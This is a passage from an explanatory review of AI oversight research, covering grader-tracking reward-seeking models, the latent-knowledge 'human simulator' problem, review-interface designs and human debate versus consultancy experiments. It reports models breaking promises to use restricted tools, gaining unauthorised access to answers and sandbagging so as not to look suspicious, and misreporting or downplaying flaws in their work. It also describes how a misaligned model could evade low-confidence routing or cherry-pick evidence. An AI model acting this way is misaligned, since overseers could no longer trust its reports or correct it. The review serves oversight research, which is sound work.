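They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, and prove that the right penalty prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model. They haven't tried it in training. It also requires somebody to know that the belief is false, and an overseer out of their depth would not know that.

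### Models that track their grader

Nothing described so far requires a model to have any idea of who is rating it, but a more capable model may form one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one.

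Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed to test whether they care about their developers' wishes or follow their grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The first copy should be more honest if the model cares about its developers' wishes, and the second if it follows its grader.

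Researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

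The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would earn reward. An overseer who tested it under those conditions would have learned little about how it behaved under others.

The same drift appeared on neutral matters of coding style, where the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. The size of the drift varied by task, and the results come from one training run of a model that is now old. Safety training might have reduced the effect, or might have taught the model that graders like honesty.

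A reward-seeking model would tend to write whatever explanation its grader will accept, sometimes knowing that the user wants something else. This case falls between the two routes, because the model chooses to mislead but may seek nothing beyond the reward for the current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts this motive with scheming, in which a model cooperates with training to protect longer-term aims.

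### Two reporters with the same record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment that shows why good behaviour in training might not reveal which kind of model an overseer has. In it, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering to predict the video correctly in those cases.

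The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* puts what the AI knows into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

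In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and get the same score in training. They differ only when the video is misleading, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. If people label 10 of 1,000 cases wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990. Training would then favour the human simulator, which tells people what they already think.

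Obvious fixes have flaws. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state, since a human simulator mostly ignores it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, and don't claim that the human simulator is likely. They find it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural thing for a model to learn. A human simulator could arise through training without having any hidden aims. But a model with hidden aims could adopt the same policy deliberately, and its record would look just as good.

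### How honesty can buy trust

Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 90% likely to be honest, 5% likely to be a careless deceiver that misleads in one out of twenty checkable cases, and 5% likely to be a selective deceiver that misleads only where nobody can check. The overseer then checks 100 claims and finds all of them honest.

The overseer is right to trust the model more than before, since it is now almost 95% likely to be honest. The chance of a careless deceiver falls to about 0.03%. But the chance of a selective deceiver rises slightly, to 5.3%, and no number of further checks of the same kind would reduce it. That remaining risk matters because the overseer may well rely on the model most for the claims they can't check.

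People may extend this trust too far, as many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did with the always-right adviser.

### Objections to the strategic route

The risk of being caught might not deter a model from deceiving its overseer. If the penalty for being caught were nine times the gain from success, deception would make sense only when its chance of success was above 90%. Occasional deep checks by a better-equipped reviewer could lower the chance below 90% in many cases, but a model that chooses when to deceive needs only one case where it stays above 90%. The penalty may also be small, because overseers often can't tell malice from error and might only ask for a correction.

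The model would also need accurate information about what its overseer can and can't check. It could easily misjudge this, and Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present at all. But training can unintentionally supply much of this information. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass tests that its evaluators had not yet written. In Li and Yin's work, a simple model of readers was enough to choose explanations that changed the readers' decisions.

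The most serious objection is that there is little evidence of such intent in current models. Developers' safety reports from 2026, known as system cards, contain some relevant cases. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose to mislead based on what an overseer would notice, but it seems to have been protecting its result on one task, and it wrote its reason where researchers could read it.

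Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. A model would need this awareness to deceive a grader strategically, but having it doesn't mean the model intends to deceive.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as downplaying problems in their work, but this misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent". This sounds more like the training route, or reward-seeking, than a long-term plan.

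Some of the direct measurements are encouraging. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's report on those models, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, although models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when researchers told them to.

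Developers do not always become more confident with each release. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers complain that Anthropic disclosed some safety regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline.

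These reports are fairly good evidence against models that deceive carelessly, since tests would probably have caught them by now. They are weaker evidence against models that deceive selectively, which would pass the same tests. The strategic route is therefore hard to rule out, but that is no reason to think it likely. The training route requires far fewer assumptions, and the shopping assistants are an example of it in a model that had the facts available.

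## Changing what the overseer sees, and when

The fourth premise is that the overseer lacks a check that would expose the error. The easiest remedies keep the same model and overseer, and change only what the overseer sees or when. A company could introduce most of them by redesigning its review page.

These measures often make overseers accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong, but they can still be worthwhile. If an overseer who accepted 80% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones now accepts 60% and 30%, they reject more good work, but each approval multiplies the odds that the output is right by 2 instead of 1.3. A measure also has to work when the model knows about it. None of the experiments below included a model that was trying to get around the procedure, so we can only reason about whether these measures would still work.

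### Answering before seeing the advice

Hospitals use checklists and enforced pauses to make doctors reconsider a quick diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied such *cognitive forcing functions* to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

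When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice from 8% to 27%, but the share was 49% among people with no AI.

Accuracy over all the meals barely changed (56% and 57%), which implies that acceptance of right advice fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The odds that a suggestion was right were therefore about 1.4 times as high among the suggestions people followed as among all suggestions, instead of 1.1 times. The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply making them wait.

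Buçinca and colleagues designed the interruptions to make people think about the case in front of them instead of relying on a general impression of the AI. The interruptions made the system less popular, and participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. If a team chose its review tool by asking reviewers which one they preferred, it might well pick the one that protected them least from the AI's mistakes.

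Answering first is not strong protection against a persuasive model. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the participants answered before they talked to their adviser, and many still gave up correct answers. Answering first also requires an overseer who can form an answer. A reviewer with ten minutes can't write four hundred lines of login code, but before reading the model's description, they could note which files the change should touch and which tests it should pass.

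The interface should hide the overseer's first answer from the model, because a model that could see it could aim its explanation at the answer's weak points. Even then, the model could limit its bad work to questions on which overseers have no firm view.

### Source passages instead of an argument

The overseer could also see the material a verdict is based on, without the model's argument for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and written them to fool readers. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

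| What people saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 51% | 1.20 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 1.72 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.34 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 1.53 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 1.66 |

(Only the groups in the third and fourth rows saw ChatGPT's verdict. For the other groups, "agreed" means that people reached the same answer.)

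People shown the explanation accepted far more wrong verdicts than people shown the passages, even though overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this and choose the explanation, because it took people one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Adding the explanation to the passages seemed to raise agreement with both right and wrong verdicts, but neither increase was statistically significant with 16 people in each group.

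Passages help because readers have to draw their own conclusions from text the model has not reworded. They help less when the search misses evidence. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine forms of assistance for raters checking the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them.

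Unaided raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% on the first group and left it about the same, at 64.0%, on the second. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy on the first group rose to 86%, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the second, even though the page warned that the AI's summary could be misleading.

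The quotations therefore avoided the usual trade-off. This may be partly because the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. In those cases, its quotations would point towards the right answer even though its verdict was wrong. A model acting to get its verdict accepted would leave such evidence out.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer helped them on difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Professional overseers are presumably more like these practised raters.

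*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could use both explanations and evidence. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, included the experiment later that year. For each of eight claims, 208 participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

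| Explanation shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

The differences between the groups were not significant, so explanations did not clearly increase overreliance when the evidence was close at hand. But they did reduce reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Only three of the 208 people opened no documents, whereas most of Theta's users never opened a source. Theta's links led to outside websites, which may account for much of the difference.

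People who said they used the evidence more often tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of −0.29), and people who used the explanations more often tended to trust it more (0.26). The thesis describes this trust as self-reported reliance. Both correlations are fairly weak, and the distrust may have come first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Getting a trusting overseer to open the documents might therefore not make them more sceptical. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show what effect the explanations would have had alone.

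If a model had information that its overseer would see only evidence, it could select that evidence to persuade. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked passages could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are longer than those in their study. They had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. A model could select true quotations full of statistics, much as it could run ten tests and report only the three that passed.

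It therefore matters which system does the searching. In the study by Si and colleagues, a separate search system chose the passages, while DeepMind's fact-checker chose its own quotations, an arrangement that guarantees only that each quotation is real.

### The case for and against

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT explain both why each claim was true and why it was false, and showed people the two explanations side by side. Compared with a single explanation, this cut agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but it also cut agreement with right ones from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. People shown opposing explanations have to choose between two answers instead of being given one, and they don't always choose correctly. Showing both explanations worked no better than showing the passages.

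When people described how they had decided, the most common reason (41.8%) was that one side seemed stronger. In another 26.9% of cases, both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer models probably fail in this way less often. In one case where ChatGPT did argue for a false claim, it stated that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth, and some readers believed it.

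DeepMind's experiment included a similar condition, in which raters saw two full outputs from the fact-checker arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters did no better or worse than unaided raters, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the outputs, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

A larger test suggests that offering alternatives can backfire. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and models' statements that might be lies. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not defer to the answer it was most confident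 in.

On items that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, the majority answer of three raters was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On items that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with help. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was also on the list, raters who chose from the list did worse than chance on two of the datasets, picking the correct answer only 11% and 16% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its rationale for the wrong one was probably more convincing.

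In another condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong, and rose by 11.5 points on those it got right. Gemini left raters little to do, filling in 96% of the parts on one dataset.

Most worryingly for oversight, people who saw candidate answers recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans and those who saw the divided questions recognised 84.9%, compared with 89.7% for people working alone. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the gap.

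If the same model writes the arguments for and against an answer, a fact the model lacks will be missing from both sides, even if it would settle the question. A misaligned model would also control how strong each side looked. Since many people decide by comparing the two, a weak case against the answer it was promoting could persuade them more than no opposing case at all. Having a second, opposed model argue the other side removes that control, but the second model's arguments may also mislead.

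### Matching the explanation to the overseer's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the presentation according to how much people trusted the AI at that moment. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, revised their answer if they wished, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms.

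When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust in it was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. Both errors seemed to come from doctors judging the AI in general instead of the individual case.

The researchers therefore showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, they showed a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both. At high trust, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and also improved final accuracy, so people were not just rejecting more advice. Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A forced ten-second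 pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance at high trust.

These groups had only 20 to 30 people each, and the method depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately enough. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which overseers rarely do.

Overseers are likely to be least careful with a model that has always been right, and the high-trust half of the scheme addresses this weakness. But a misaligned model with a clean record would write the counter-explanation for its own harmful change, and could raise a trivial doubt while leaving out the serious one. The pause is safer here because the model writes nothing for it.

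The low-trust half could do harm when distrust is justified. Distrust was often a mistake with an assistant that was right about 70% of the time, but an overseer with good reason to distrust a misaligned model would receive extra arguments in its favour. An oversight process could use only the high-trust half.

### Keeping the judgements apart

An explanation can't persuade an overseer who never sees it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

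The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation. In the three where it did worse, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they could barely do without help. The procedure required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

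The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, which is a serious problem for oversight. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time.

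The reason is that, with two possible answers, the procedure approves the AI's answer if *either* person independently reaches it. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for approving the model's answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two people reaches it | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| One person reaches it | 80% | 20% | 4 |
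| Both of two people reach it | 64% | 4% | 16 |

An overseer who worries more about approving something harmful than about delay could keep the separate judgements and require both people to approve. This would reject over a third of the right answers in the example. The real multiplier would also be lower than 16, because people tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

Under any of these rules, a model gains nothing by writing a better explanation. It could still cheat on questions that people tend to get wrong on their own. The method also needs people who can judge the work without help. In the login case, reviewers could at least examine the code and record a verdict before reading the model's description.

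Overseers have less work if they are consulted only when the AI is unsure. DeepMind's fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. Alone, it was 87.7% accurate. Letting people decide the low-confidence cases raised accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the quotations raised it to 91.3%. The true gains may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they scored, and some of the people who saw quotations had already practised the task.

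Later attempts on other tasks gained much less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, since always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But across the 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and model they tried, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, because the measures could not reliably identify when the person was right.

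Sending people only the cases where a model's confidence is low also gives a misaligned model a simple way to avoid human review. If it gave the same wrong verdict on every attempt, its confidence would be 100%, and no person would see the case.

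## Human judges with one adviser or two opposed advisers

An overseer could also hear from a second model, which might supply facts that the first leaves out if it had an incentive to defeat the first. Researchers test this idea by comparing two procedures. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer, and a judge may question the model before deciding. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and the judge decides between the answers.

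### One adviser

Most consultancy experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign one of the two to the consultant at random.
2. The consultant argues for the assigned answer, whether or not it is true.
3. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies, often for three rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer.

This procedure models the worst case of oversight through explanations. Half the time, the consultant argues for a wrong answer, and nobody else tells the judge what it has left out. The judge can ask questions, but only the consultant answers them. In the login case, a reviewer who asked whether any session now lasts longer would have to decide whether to believe the reply.

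A misaligned model would still have two advantages over a consultant: it could choose which falsehood to defend, and it would have a good record on everything else.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a variant called *open consultancy*, in which the model defends an answer it produced itself. This is closer to how people normally use a model, but it makes the judge's accuracy depend on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the judge is right about 60% of the time. If the model is right nine times in ten, the judge's accuracy rises to 79%, although the judge is no better at catching errors and would score 90% by accepting every answer.

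Accuracy in open consultancy therefore depends heavily on the model's ability. An overseer worried about a single harmful output needs to know the 63% figure, and assigning answers at random produces enough wrong ones to measure it. The wrong answers in open consultancy are also the model's own mistakes rather than assigned falsehoods. They may be more convincing because the model itself found them plausible, but they aren't attempts to deceive.

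### Two opposed advisers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making statements and can reply to each other.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins.

Only one of the two models can win, and the winner earns the reward, so training encourages each model to look for faults in the other's case.

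Suppose the first model in the login case writes that users will notice nothing. Its opponent replies that expired sessions now last an extra day, and cites the line of code responsible. Whether the first model disputes this or concedes, the reviewer now has to understand one line instead of four hundred. An opponent can also add what a selective report leaves out, such as six failed tests when the first model mentions only three that passed.

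Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere. The lying model must defend every point its opponent attacks, while the honest one needs to find only one flaw that the judge can understand. If the claim holds, at equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its strategy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie.

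Whether the claim holds depends partly on the judge, because exposing a flaw achieves nothing unless the judge recognises it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. By this measure, a design fails on any question where a falsehood is more persuasive than the truth, however well the honest model argues. Some false arguments are also too long to refute in the time available, and these need a different remedy.

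### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about long reading passages did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but let judges take part in the discussion. The advisers could read a story and quote from it, while the judges decided without reading it. The table shows how often the judges were right.

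| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

The people were probably more skilled advisers than the AI models of 2023. If so, skill improved the results of debate and worsened those of consultancy. This fits the judges' mistakes in consultancy, many of which arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A more skilled consultant can presumably hide evidence better, but in a debate the opponent can quote the missing passage.

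Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found that debate also had an advantage over consultancy when the advisers were AIs. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas an overseer should expect a single adviser's persuasiveness to make judges less accurate. This result is the strongest early evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim.

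These experiments suited debate unusually well. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate can win here by showing the judge evidence from the hidden passage. A quotation from the story, which anyone can understand, settles many questions. The judge is more like a code reviewer with no time to read the code than someone who lacks the training to weigh real evidence cited by both sides of a dispute.

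### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose questions on which judges already had strong views. Of the 68 judges, half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Judges answered before and after hearing from one or two advisers over three rounds, during which they could ask questions. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, an old model, and had scientific sources to cite.

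Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Readers can use the number of sessions of each type to calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 1.6 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
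| After debate | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

(In a debate, the right and wrong answers compete directly, so the two rates add up to 100%.)

The consultant made judges more likely to accept whichever answer it defended, and their approval became weaker evidence that the answer was right than before they heard any argument. Debate raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. An overseer facing one harmful output would have a 30% chance of approving it after a debate, compared with 63% after a consultancy. However, judges accepted fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy.

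In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of the sessions where it contradicted them. Of the judges who had been right, 51% gave up their answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance, but their figures suggest that judges switched more often than they resisted.

Most of the benefit of debate came from keeping judges who were right from changing to the wrong answer. Among judges who were least sure of their first answer, 41% of those who were right changed to the wrong one after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. Among the most confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. Debate wasn't clearly better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong.

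The advantage was also larger for judges who accepted the consensus, who were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptical judges were right 69% of the time after debates and 64% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, each person judged about seven claims in consultancies and nine in debates, so the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would.

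### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger experiment with a stronger adviser, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of the 507 participants chose between a true statement and a false one. One pair, for example, was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only paid for exploratory research into them. Participants rated their confidence, went through one of five procedures, and then answered again.

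In the basic debate condition, 92 people read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The size of the first improvement is hard to interpret because people in the debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left them more room to improve. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could also be chance. Looking at who changed their mind is more informative.

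| | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

The consultant changed many minds, but people who were initially right switched answers about as often as people who were initially wrong. In the debates, people who were initially wrong switched much more often than those who were right. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy and caused far fewer new ones.

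Consultancy also made people overconfident, so how sure they felt afterwards was a misleading guide to the quality of the consultant's advice. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. Confidence rose less after debates, from 58 to 68.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a different question about the same subject, to see whether they had learned something general. These participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the original question, but this was too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

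People chatted with the consultant but could only read the debate, so the two procedures differed in more than the number of advisers. Some of the consultant's influence may have come from the conversation itself, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

Judges still made many errors in the successful result. At 57.6% accuracy, a judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.4. People who began with a false belief about the whole subject, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% but were still wrong more often than right. Weaker AI models did not benefit consistently when they judged the same debates. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of one leading model, GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy appeared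 to fall.

### Rhetoric in detective debates

Carro and colleagues' debaters used no special tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, tested what happens when one side does. For each of four short detective stories, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had found that person especially suspicious. The judges never saw the story. They read six speeches (two describing the scene, two making accusations and two replying) and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit.

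Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring* builds the argument around facts that the judge read first.
- *Verbosity* adds words and supporting detail without changing the overall argument.
- *Fallacies* are faulty patterns of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon* dresses the argument in legal or forensic language.

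The truthful side used each technique in some cases and the false side used it in others, so that its effect could be separated from the effect of being right. Across 369 participants, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant alone, and the experiment was too small to tell which worked best.

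Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary padding or jargon. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever swayed its judge, so the selected debates may be more relevant to oversight than ordinary ones.

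Another limitation of the design is that the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches at a time, so the opponent was still answering the original argument. It could not point out that a long speech added nothing or that an argument rested on a false choice. Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose such flaws, so the experiment measures how judges respond to unchallenged rhetoric. A debater that could respond might reduce the effect, though by how much is unknown.

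Judges rarely spotted the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched one. Only 30% could name the manipulated side, and only 11% could name the technique. Judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it less often (48% against 63%), which may mean that noticing the manipulation protected them, or that people were readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected. Judges who were familiar with a technique followed it as often as those who were not.

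Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and the truthful side went first in only two of the four, so those two stories may simply have been easier.

Judges named the culprit in only about half of the debates, no better than chance, and they did no better on the debates that nobody had manipulated. Liu and colleagues did not ask for verdicts before the debate or include a consultant, so it isn't clear whether the debates helped at all. One story suggests that many judges gave more weight to the wrong evidence, even though both sides had equal access to the facts. The real thief of a diamond necklace had left heel marks in a carpet, while the innocent suspect had coat pockets large enough to hide it. Among judges who explained their verdict,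 29 of 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of 16 who relied on something else.

### How both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether people's answers improved after an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept the facts of a case the same and measured how much verdicts changed when one side changed its style. A debate can help people find the truth on average even if things unrelated to the truth, such as style, also influence their verdicts.

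Suppose the shift of 8.6 points applied to Carro and colleagues' debates, where people were right 57.6% of the time. If only the false side used the techniques, accuracy would fall to 49%, and the debates would be no better than guessing. If only the truthful side used them, it would rise to 66%. (This is just an illustration, because the two experiments used very different questions.)

If both debaters used rhetorical tricks, the effects might largely cancel out. Nothing in the experiment suggests that rhetoric works only for falsehoods, and an honest debater trained to win would have the same reason to use it. The outcome would still be poor if judges then decided by style more often than by evidence. A debater defending a false claim may also need the tricks more, because there is less evidence for it.

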